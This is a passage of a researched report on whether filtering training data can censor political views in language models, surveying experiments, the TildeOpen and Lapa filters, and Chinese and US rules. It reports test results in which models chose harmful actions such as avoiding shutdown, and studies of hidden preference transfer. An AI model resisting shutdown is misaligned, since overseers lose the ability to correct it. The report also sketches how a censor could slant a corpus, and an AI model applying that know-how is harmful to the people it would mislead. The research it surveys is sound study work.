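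They trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, then calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the model trained without medical documents only matched an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When they blanked out words instead, the model only matched one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. Both gaps widened as the models grew. For the same loss of medical ability, blanking out words also reduced the models' ability in biology less than removing documents did.

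Labeling individual words is harder than labeling documents. Rathi and Radford labeled 8.2 million tokens using patterns of activity inside an existing language model, some of which respond to medical text. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the labels. When they corrupted the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker, though further errors mattered less. They infer that a weak classifier could still work well if set to remove more text, but they tested this only on their best classifier.

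Rough labels were less of an obstacle. A word classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on word labels. A large word classifier also outperformed the small, poor classifier whose output it learned from, whereas a large document classifier did worse than the one it learned from. If the same holds for political text, a censor could build a filter that works on single phrases using only a set of banned articles and a set of approved ones. Political text would be harder to filter than medical text, though, because a government's critics and supporters share much of their vocabulary.

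After Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to chat, the models answered ordinary questions about health, the missing subject, with fluent nonsense. One answer began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A model trained without certain political material might likewise invent answers, which could reveal the gap to an informed user and mislead everyone else.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. Their largest model was tiny by the standards of 2026, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* were less than four times larger. No public experiment has tested a filter of this kind on a model nearly as large as the leading commercial ones.

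### Knowledge and behaviour

Some earlier research on filtering aimed to change how models behave rather than what they know. In *Mitigating Harm in Language Models with Conditional-Likelihood Filtration* (2021), Ngo and colleagues wrote a set of hateful or otherwise harmful phrases and used a language model to calculate how likely each phrase was to follow a given document. They removed the documents that made the phrases most likely. Models trained on the remaining documents were less likely to produce harmful text. This kind of filter can detect an attitude without a list of words associated with it, so a censor could adapt it by replacing the harmful phrases with a protest movement's slogans.

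Making a model produce less harmful text by default is a weaker achievement than making it unable to produce such text. The experiments on toxic language found that models trained on cleaner text can be harder to correct afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models from one such study and found that they were not consistently more resistant to further training than unfiltered ones. The filtered models were also vulnerable to prompts containing examples of bad behaviour.

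O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering worked for biology but not for toxicity because the first involves knowledge and the second a propensity. In their account, knowledge, such as how a particular virus mutates, is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. A propensity, such as insulting people, going along with harmful requests or following a set of principles, does not depend on precise facts, so a model can acquire it from many kinds of text. The results fit this hypothesis, but biology and toxicity differ in other ways too, and nobody has yet varied the type of content while holding the amount of text and the quality of the classifier constant.

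Political censorship involves both facts and propensities. The date of a massacre, the death toll and the name of the general who ordered it are facts, and for an obscure event they may appear in only a few thousand documents. The belief that a government should answer to the courts is closer to a propensity. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that a developer could remove a model's knowledge of the massacre, but much weaker evidence that a developer could remove the belief.

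### Changing how a corpus portrays AI

Experiments on how text about AI affects a model's own behaviour come closer to testing values. The web has many stories about machines that deceive or overthrow people, and a model trained on them might come to expect AIs to behave this way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as the baseline.

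They trained three further models. For one, they used a keyword list to filter out most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent machines and non-human characters. This removed about 9% of the web text. For the other two, they kept the whole corpus and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the training data, that showed AI systems in difficult situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The documents included news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and film summaries.

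The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding being shut down. The synthetic documents dealt with situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action, before any post-training:

| Training data | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
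|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed the model's behaviour considerably, but adding favourable documents changed it much more. Doing both worked about as well as only adding documents. Many of the favourable documents described an AI that considered the harmful action and rejected it, so the model learned both the preferred choice and the argument against the harmful one. A propagandist could do the same by leaving a critic's work in the corpus and adding essays that state the critic's case and then dismiss it.

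Adding documents was also cheaper. When the team added them only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they added them from the beginning. The high cost of retraining, which protects users against late censorship, is therefore less of a barrier to adding text than to removing it.

These results are limited evidence about politics. The filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, favourable or not, so it was mostly a topic filter. The questions offered only two choices, and the team could afford only one training run for each version. The subject was also unusual, because the documents described what an AI assistant does and the team tested the model in that role. An essay about press freedom gives a model less direct guidance on how to behave.

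### Whether later training overrides the corpus

Nearly everyone uses models that have been through post-training, so a value from pretraining matters only if it survives that step. In Tice's experiment, much of the effect of pretraining survived. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with favourable documents. The model trained with documents about badly behaved AI did better than the unfiltered one after post-training, though it had done worse before. This resembles the finding that a model trained on some 4chan text was easier to correct, and it suggests that a developer cannot predict a finished model's values just by counting the texts on each side.

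*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that earlier training documents can affect what a model learns later. Two models given identical examples of good behaviour in post-training adopted different values because they had previously been trained on different documents about the values their developer wanted.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect can be fragile. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about a fictional shipping business. Some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who followed an ethical charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same decision. When the motives later conflicted, a model trained on 190 million tokens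 about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Changing 2% of the examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%.

The model with the altered examples still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. This is a serious failure for a company that wants safe behaviour, but it might not bother a censor, whose main concern is what a chatbot tells people. The experiment also suggests that a censor who controls only pretraining could lose influence over a model's decisions to whoever does the post-training.

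### Political opinions in training data

The best-known early experiment on political text is Feng and colleagues' *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), which continued the pretraining of small existing models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved in the direction of the text. A later experiment did something similar with Chinese state media. Both added partisan text to models already trained on a mixed corpus, so neither tested what happens when one side is left out of training entirely.

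Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the balance of opinions more precisely, though in post-training. In one experiment, they chose 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They made eleven training sets, with the Democratic share of answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on them. They did the same for differences in education and religion.

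On questions the training covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance. A model that saw one group's answer 70% of the time tended to side with that group more than 70% of the time. Having the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration but did not remove the preference. The models also moved towards the more common side on questions the training did not cover, but less strongly. Nearly all of this shift occurred as a group's share rose from 30% to 70%.

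Pretraining may work differently, because only a small part of a corpus concerns any one dispute and opinions appear in essays and arguments instead of survey answers. If it works the same way, a censor could get most of the available effect without coming close to eliminating a view. Reducing critical texts from 70% to 30% would then have a larger effect than reducing them from 30% to the 4% in the earlier example.

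Liu and colleagues could reverse the preferences they had created, but the data required depended on the training method. Further training on a balanced set of example answers brought a model back to an even split wherever it had started. With training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a balanced set was not enough, and a model with an extreme preference needed a set in which the opposing side had a clear majority. People who suspect that a model is slanted might therefore fail to correct it with a balanced dataset.

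Post-training may also change a model's output more than its internal political distinctions. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a pattern of internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It then used 84 prompts to compare the model before and after post-training, and concluded that post-training left the partisan structure intact. This finding alone does not show whether that structure affects the answers people receive.

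The evidence on pretraining itself is a correlation. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compared three families of models with their training corpora on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. The stances of the corpora and the models had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and most of the base models already showed the pattern before post-training. But the corpora all took very similar stances. Without a corpus that leans the other way, researchers can't tell whether a different balance of texts would have produced a different model.

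### Why an idea is harder to remove than a fact

Together, the experiments show that a developer can remove much of a compact body of technical knowledge from a model with little harm to its other abilities. Removing a widely expressed political idea is probably harder, for several reasons, and the experiments do not establish that it can be done.

Politically slanted texts are harder to identify than biology texts. The biology keyword list caught 98% of its targets. The researchers who studied the three model families combined two language models of about 30 billion parameters each to identify political leanings. The combination missed 41% of left-leaning and 25% of right-leaning news articles that people had labelled, and 19% and 11% in a smaller set of web documents that took a clear side on policy. By the selection formula, a filter that misses 41% of critical texts would reduce a critical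 share of 30% to about 15%, even if it removed nothing else by mistake. One that misses 19% would reduce it to about 8%.

Filtering out criticism of a government may leave other texts that convey the same ideas. The government's supporters quote its critics to answer them, and novels and histories of other countries make similar arguments about other rulers. A model trained on texts about corruption and courts elsewhere might reconstruct the missing criticism, but it could not infer how many people were killed at a particular place on a particular day.

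A model can even pick up an attitude from text that never states it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes this for beliefs about the self, such as being worthless or capable. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model that preferred a particular animal paraphrased text, and a second copy of the same model became more likely to share the preference after training on the paraphrases. Strict checks that the paraphrases were faithful did not prevent this. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to them and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The effect has appeared mainly between copies of one model, so it may not apply to text by human authors. But when developers have models rewrite web pages, neither a censor nor an auditor can be sure of finding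 every source of an opinion by reading the text.

These obstacles matter less to a censor who only wants the model to treat an idea as a fringe view. In the experiments on AI behaviour and survey answers, changing the balance of the training text shifted a model's default position without anyone having to find every document on the other side.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to remove one side of a political dispute from a corpus, train a model from scratch on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on both sides. No published experiment appears to have done this.

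The nearest substitutes are models trained only on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, including TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913, and the Ranke-4B family, with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares others with cut-offs as early as 1875. A 1913 cut-off excludes writing by the Soviet Union's defenders as well as its critics, along with almost everything else written since, so it cannot isolate the effect of one missing view.

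A proper test would need at least five corpora of equal size:

1. the original text;
2. the text with most of the documents on one side of the dispute removed;
3. the text with most of the documents on the other side removed;
4. the text with the same number of documents on the subject removed, whatever view they take;
5. the text with the same number of documents removed at random.

Comparing the second and third corpora would show whether the filter moves opinions toward the surviving text. The fourth would separate the effect of losing a viewpoint from that of losing information about the subject, and the fifth would control for the smaller amount of original text. The researchers should train several models on each corpus to allow for chance, then give them all the same post-training. Repeating the test with a half, nine-tenths and all of one side removed would show how complete a filter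 has to be to move opinions.

Researchers should also measure facts and opinions separately. A model might still describe every event in the dispute correctly but take one side by default, or seem neutral but fail to explain the missing side's best argument. They could prompt the model for that argument, test whether it can identify the argument in a user's prompt, and measure how much of the removed text would restore it. If the hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance* is right, the filter should affect precise facts much more than general attitudes.

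The cost is high but not prohibitive. Each of Tice's training runs took about 20,000 hours on a single high-end chip. Three runs for each of the five corpora would take about 300,000 hours, or $600,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Starting from one shared base model and varying only the last part of training would be cheaper, but that model's training data would already include both sides.

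## What model builders' own filters have removed

No published experiment has removed one side of a political dispute from a corpus, but some developers have disclosed enough about the filters they use for outsiders to check the results. Most of these developers wanted to reduce harm or raise quality. The developers of two recent models, one Latvian and one Ukrainian, also set out to remove Russian propaganda.

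### Who disappears along with harmful text

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over the same web pages to see whose names disappeared. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and found that developers now disclose less about harm filters than they did a few years ago. Google's report on its Gemma model mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without describing them. They found no account of harm filtering in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

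The researchers could therefore test only filters that they could rebuild or get access to:

- two word lists, namely the one behind C4 and a shortened version of HateBase, a vocabulary of hate speech;
- three toxicity classifiers, namely Perspective, profanity-check and the one that the Allen Institute used for its Dolma corpus;
- two quality classifiers, one trained to prefer Wikipedia and the other OpenWebText.

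They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. Software found the names of people in these pages and matched them to 10.8 million entries from Wikidata, a public database that records details such as gender, birthplace and occupation. Stranisci and Hardmeier then sorted the mentions into four groups. Their "post-colonial" groups combine people from formerly colonised countries with members of minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the average number of mentions in a sample and the share that each filter removed:

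| | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
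| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women scarcer in training data. The direction is fairly clear, except for Perspective, where the groups hardly differ. The C4 list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, and profanity-check did so about four times as often. But the overall balance barely changed. By the figures in their table, women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 list. The OpenWebText quality classifier raised women's share to 24.7% because it removed so many mentions of men.

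The real losses from a word list would be larger, because the researchers removed only the sentences that contained a listed word, while C4's developers discarded the whole page.

Some of the lost text was what the filters were supposed to catch. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common for Western women before filtering. The men whose mentions the filters removed had much the same occupations as those whose mentions remained. Other removals were plainly mistakes. The five HateBase entries that matched most often included "married to", "of white" and "slave", the last of which would catch any history of slavery.

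What counted as harmful also depended on the filter. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. The quality classifiers were poor substitutes for either harm filter. The OpenWebText classifier removed 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that the harm filters flagged.

The study counts only people notable enough for Wikidata, which lists more men than women and more Westerners than others. It misses ordinary people and mentions of groups that do not name anyone. Stranisci and Hardmeier also did not train models on the filtered text, so their figures measure what the filters removed, but not whether the removal changed any model's answers.

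Concern about such losses goes back to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list was originally made to keep crude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It removed 30 million of 395 million documents, about 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The average discarded page was therefore more than three times as long as the average page kept, probably because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

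Only 31% of a sample of the discarded pages fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages mentioning sexual orientation, including some about legislation on same-sex marriage. It also removed 42% of the documents that software classified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets and census data for the places they came from, so its labels are rough, but labelling errors would not easily explain so wide a gap. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using such lists.

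### How Tilde filtered Russian text

In September 2025 the Latvian company Tilde released TildeOpen, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. The announcement from LUMI, the European supercomputer Tilde used to train it, described the model as "aligned with European values". *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the team filtered out Russian state propaganda, an approach they believed to be new.

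Tilde began by blocking web domains in every language. Since March 2022 the European Union has prohibited the distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets, and Latvia's media regulator has restricted further sites. Tilde blocked these domains, along with the Pravda network, a group of sites that spread pro-Russian material in many languages. Bergmanis and colleagues describe this as a legal obligation and not an editorial choice. That can be true of only part of the blocklist, because the team also used its own custom lists. The EU rules they cite concern broadcasting and distribution, and whether the law also forbids training a model on the same text is a separate question.

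The team still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian text in the remaining Russian data, so it added a second step for Russian alone. It sorted the documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds words that tend to appear together, and deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. If the deleted documents were of average length, they contained roughly 4 billion tokens, more than all the distinct Macedonian text in the corpus.

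Bergmanis and colleagues justify the second step by pointing to censorship in Russia. Amendments to the criminal code in March 2022 made public opposition to the war punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and another law later that year extended the restrictions on what the state calls LGBT propaganda. They argue that Russian web text on these subjects therefore mostly repeats a view that the state has enforced, and that a model trained on it would learn that view as if Russians had freely reached it. They write that the text in the corpus's other languages comes from places where people can and do disagree in public.

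### Does the justification hold?

The argument is right that if a state has already removed one side of a debate from the web, a developer who keeps everything passes the state's censorship on to the model. Deleting all text on that subject in one language can correct the balance across the corpus.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 Russian-language documents about the war, of which 900 support the Kremlin's account, and 1,000 in other languages, of which 200 support it. Pro-Kremlin documents make up 55% of the corpus (1,100 of 2,000). Deleting all the Russian documents reduces that share to 20% (200 of 1,000), almost as low as the 18% (200 of 1,100) left by deleting only the 900 pro-Kremlin ones. Deleting them all is a topic filter within Russian, since it removes supporters and critics alike, but it works as a viewpoint filter on the corpus as a whole.

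Filtering also removes the 100 Russian documents that dispute the Kremlin's account. They hardly affect the overall percentage, but they are all the Russian-language dissent in the example. They might include a soldier's testimony or untranslated reporting by exiled journalists. Similarly, a cluster with keywords about gay life would contain abuse, but also personal stories, health advice and arguments for equal rights. Deleting the cluster makes those stories, advice and arguments scarcer in Russian, which is what the Russian law aims to do, although Tilde's team wanted the opposite.

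The justification also applies to only some of the text that the filter removed. The laws date from 2022, but the large web datasets that Tilde used include pages from earlier years. A Russian historian's 2010 article about Stalin's camps could easily have been in a deleted history cluster. Many people outside Russia also write in Russian, including in Latvia itself, where it is the first language of a large minority. Bergmanis and colleagues do not report what share of the deleted documents supported the state's position, so readers cannot judge how much dissenting writing was removed along with the propaganda.

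The team also did not apply its reasoning to other languages. The corpus has about 36 billion distinct tokens of Turkish and 34 billion of Hungarian, and neither went through a topic filter. Turkey has jailed many journalists, and in 2021 Hungary restricted what minors may see about homosexuality. There is a case for treating Russian differently, because Russia's wartime laws are harsher and its government spreads propaganda abroad on a large scale. But these are differences of degree, and Tilde set no general threshold of censorship above which it would filter a language. Tilde told The Recursive, in *AI Shouldn't Be English-Centric*, that propaganda in the smaller languages had also been a challenge to filter out.

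The largest gap is that nobody has measured whether the filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues did not evaluate TildeOpen for political bias, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. They explain that standard bias tests do not exist for most of their languages and that translated American tests would be misleading. This is a good reason not to test all 34 languages, but a weaker reason to test none. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* describes an Estonian test that asks models questions about 14 propaganda themes in English, Estonian and Russian, all of which TildeOpen supports. *What does AI think about Ukraine?* reports a comparison of 27 open models on ten subjects. TildeOpen has not been trained as an assistant, so testers would need to adapt the questions.

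Tilde could not isolate the filter's effect by testing only the finished model. It would also have to train a second model with the deleted clusters restored, and the first had already taken about 1.5 million hours of chip time. Comparing two much smaller models, one trained with those clusters and one without, would have given some indication of the effect.

Tilde was unusually open in other ways. It published the two steps, the deleted subjects, roughly how much data was lost and its reasons for filtering. Bergmanis and colleagues also admit that the strict filtering may have deprived the model of social and cultural nuance found in sources such as forums. The catalogue of the *Siku Quanshu*, by contrast, omitted the works that the censors destroyed. But Tilde's disclosure came too late for people who downloaded the model in its first six months to take the filter into account. Before the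 paper appeared, the OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no guidance on how Tilde had filtered or sampled its multilingual data. The paper also does not list the keywords or the number of clusters deleted, so an outsider could not repeat the second step exactly.

### A Ukrainian filter aimed at the argument

Tilde could have tried to remove only the propaganda and keep the rest of the discussion. A volunteer team in Ukraine and Poland took this approach with Lapa, an open-weight Ukrainian model. Lviv Polytechnic, one of the universities involved, describes Lapa as "aligned with national values".

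The project's leader, Yuriy Paniv, explained the method in dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*. The team started with pairs of texts, each containing a propaganda claim that disinformation specialists had labelled and their answer to it. It used language models to generate similar pairs, trained a classifier to estimate how true or false a text was, and removed the documents that the classifier identified as propaganda. In post-training, it used the pairs again to teach the model factual answers. This is a viewpoint filter, because a document about the war could stay in the corpus if the classifier did not identify it as propaganda.

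Lapa's builders published *Release of SOTA Ukrainian LLM and Datasets*, a collection that includes a classifier for manipulative text and two sets of pretraining data, one of higher quality and one of lower. Outsiders can run the classifier on both sets and look for mistakes. According to Lapa LLM, the builders' own tests show that the filtering was effective.

An outside test was much less favourable to Lapa. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared it with Gemma 3, the Google model it is based on, and with two other adaptations of Gemma, including a Russian-oriented one called Saiga. They gave each model ten disputes over Russian wartime claims and had it divide 100% between the factual position and the Russian one. When they asked in Russian for a careful analysis, Lapa gave the factual position an average of 50.5%, compared with 70% for Gemma and 78% for Saiga. The gap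 was widest on the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", where Lapa gave the factual position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%, although both listed similar facts. Saiga called the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa treated them as respectable historical arguments.

This resembles Chang's prediction that a model trained without undesirable text will fail to recognise it, but the filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lapa's builders filtered only the roughly 35 billion tokens they added to a model Google had already trained on trillions. Kamińska and Klynina suggest instead that the added text contained little political argument and little Russian. They had no version of Lapa trained without the filter, so they cannot tell whether it helped, did harm or made no difference. Their test also asked for percentages, which few users do. Still, the result shows that the builders' aims,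 and even their own tests, do not reliably predict how a model will answer in another language.

### Whether the removed text reveals a motive

Writers whose work is filtered out are missing from the corpus whether or not the developer meant to exclude them. The motive matters mainly for the remedy, since only a developer who removed text by accident has reason to fix the filter once somebody points out the loss.

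Many losses are side effects that developers foresaw and accepted. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a blocklist that the developers knew would include "a lot of non-harmful websites"; they preferred to block too much rather than too little. Tilde's team likewise chose its four subjects deliberately and accepted the loss of harmless discussion.

A reader who had only the discarded pages could not tell these cases apart, because both C4's discards and Tilde's would probably include pages about gay rights, some hostile and some sympathetic. Other discards would look suspicious for no good reason. The Japanese developers blocked all of Wikipedia because they planned to add it from a separate copy. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* also reports blocking it, because the team expected people to combine the corpus with collections that already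 contained Wikipedia.

A reader who compared the discarded pages with the kept ones could calculate how often the filter removed each side, but that would not establish intent. The C4 list removed African American English at almost seven times the rate of White-aligned English, though its purpose was to exclude offensive language. Tilde's clusters may have removed pro- and anti-Kremlin text at the same rate within Russian, though the purpose was to weaken one side. In that case, a reader who looked only at the Russian text would see an even-handed topic filter, and would have to examine the other languages to discover the shift in balance.

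The filter's rule and the developer's reasons are better evidence of intent. Unlike a list of swear words, a classifier trained on labelled propaganda claims has an obvious political target. Tilde's four subjects are ambiguous by themselves, but the published explanation identified the target as the Russian state's view. A developer's response to learning of a loss is also evidence. The C4 team may not have foreseen what its word list would remove, but anyone who has applied the same list unchanged since Dodge and colleagues published their audit in 2021 could have known.

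## What governments and company owners have demanded of training data

Orders from governments and company owners can reveal a filter's purpose, because whoever gives the order has to say what they want. China has set numerical limits on forbidden text in a training corpus. The US government has told its agencies not to buy models that it considers ideologically slanted. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, announced a plan to rewrite all of the company's training data. These statements show what the governments and Musk wanted, but there is much less evidence of what developers then did.

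### China's rules for training data

China's main rules for public AI services are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. These binding regulations require AI output to reflect "socialist core values", and Article 17 requires a security assessment. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that supporting documents give more practical instructions.

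TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, wrote the first detailed instructions. In an October 2023 draft, it told developers to blacklist any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or inappropriate, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The committee published the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the document gave companies a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment.

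Two national standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation built on this work and took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) covers a whole service, from its training data to its complaints procedure, and *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers the data in more detail. Both have the prefix GB/T, which means they are recommended, not compulsory. But officials can use the services standard when they register AI services that could influence public opinion, so a company that ignored it might struggle to register. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft both standards.

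Both standards limit "illegal and unhealthy" information, which they define with a list of 29 risks in four groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate socialist core values, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, pornography, and harm to the "national image";
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation.

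Unlike a filter for pornography, which removes a topic, a filter for text that harms the national image removes a viewpoint, because praise for the country would pass. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated a draft of the data standard. Its translation, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, notes that "safety" in this sense includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

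### Testing one website

Suppose a developer wants to use a forum about modern Chinese history that has 50,000 pages. Under the two standards, the developer would proceed as follows:

1. Before collecting the forum, staff check a random sample of its pages. The standards don't fix the sample size. If the staff read 200 pages and mark 13 as forbidden (6.5%), they must reject the whole forum, although about 46,750 of its pages would have been acceptable. Suppose instead that they mark eight (4%), so the forum passes.
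2. After collecting the forum, they sample it again and apply the same 5% limit.
3. They filter every page, using methods such as keyword lists, classifiers and spot checks, and record what they did. If the forum contains 2,000 forbidden pages and the filter catches 90% of them, 200 remain.
4. The remaining pages join the rest of the text. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the collection, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

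Chance has a large effect on a test of 200 pages. A forum with 4% forbidden pages would fail nearly one time in five, and one with 6% would pass about one time in three. Reviewers could also disagree about which pages to mark, since the standards don't explain when a history of a famine or a massacre harms the national image.

Under the services standard, a company's keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist core values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and the company should update it every week. The category minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides how to distribute the other 7,500. The company need not publish its list, but the categories are public, whereas the Soviet Union kept Glavlit's categories secret.

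The tests of training data measure how much forbidden text a filter misses, but not how much acceptable text it removes by mistake. Like the Qing rewards for seized books, they therefore encourage wrongful removals. A cautious developer would reject a doubtful source, because doing so would not harm its result in the assessment.

### What the percentages would miss

The 5% limit has the greatest effect on sources that specialise in a forbidden subject. In the earlier example, a corpus of one billion documents included 300,000 critical and 700,000 other texts on one topic. Suppose 200,000 of the critical texts come from exile news and human rights sites that fail the source test. Rejecting those sites would cut the critical share of texts on the topic from 30% to 12.5%, even if no other filter removed anything.

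The other 100,000 critical texts, scattered over ordinary websites, make up 0.01% of the corpus. A random sample of 4,000 items would probably contain none of them, and the corpus would fail only if reviewers found more than 160 forbidden items of any kind. The data standard adds a stricter check of at least 1,000 filtered items. The developer must have recorded any forbidden text among them and kept it out of training. That sample would usually miss the scattered texts too. A corpus could therefore pass every numerical test while containing a good deal of criticism of a particular event. Removing that criticism would depend on how well the developer's own filter worked.

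The result also depends on what the developer counts as one source. The services standard allows a source to be a domain, a supplier or an entire open dataset. If 6% of the history forum's pages were forbidden, the forum would fail as a separate source. If the forum were part of a dataset of ten million otherwise acceptable pages, its 3,000 forbidden pages would be only 0.03% of the total, and the dataset would pass.

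Another rule encourages developers to count sources this way. Under the data standard, each source must supply at least 1% of the data of its type, such as text in one language. Read literally, this allows at most 100 sources of Chinese text. A web corpus draws on far more domains, so a developer could comply only by counting large collections as single sources. The instructions for assessors support this interpretation because they apply the 1% rule to open datasets.

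### Approved text and expected answers

The standards also require developers who use foreign data to combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, and the data standard requires them to do so within the same training batch. Neither standard gives a number. "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to CSET's translation of the services standard. Mainland publishers and websites already work under state censorship, so the rule would increase the share of text in the corpus that was written under it.

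State media offer developers some ready-made domestic text, including the "mainstream values corpus" of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Neither standard requires developers to use this corpus, and its existence does not show that any model was trained on it. It would appeal to a cautious company because text chosen by the Party's own newspaper is unlikely to fail a political check.

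The rules for post-training are stricter. Under the data standard, filtered post-training data must contain no known safety risks, with no 5% allowance. The standard also recommends checking this data for conflicts with "human values". Developers must promptly delete intermediate and temporary data produced while filtering post-training data. If a company counts the discarded texts as temporary data, it would have to delete the best evidence of what the filter removed. For pretraining data, by contrast, the standard requires records that would help an auditor, including the web address of each page and contracts for purchased data.

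The services standard also covers the finished model's answers. At least 90% of sampled output must avoid the 29 risks and two others about accuracy and reliability. The developer must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not refuse, including some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that refused every political question would break this rule, so the developer has to make it answer without violating socialist core values. This favours soft censorship over hard censorship. Filtering the training data could help with this, but so could post-training.

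How strictly officials enforce these requirements is uncertain. CSET doubts that they can enforce the more demanding ones, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. JD.com's classifier for "policy-prohibited data" is consistent with the standards but does not show that the company was following them. Measurements of finished Chinese models, covered in the next section, also cannot by themselves show that a company rejected a source at the 5% limit.

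### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order states that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models on the private market, but it tells agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

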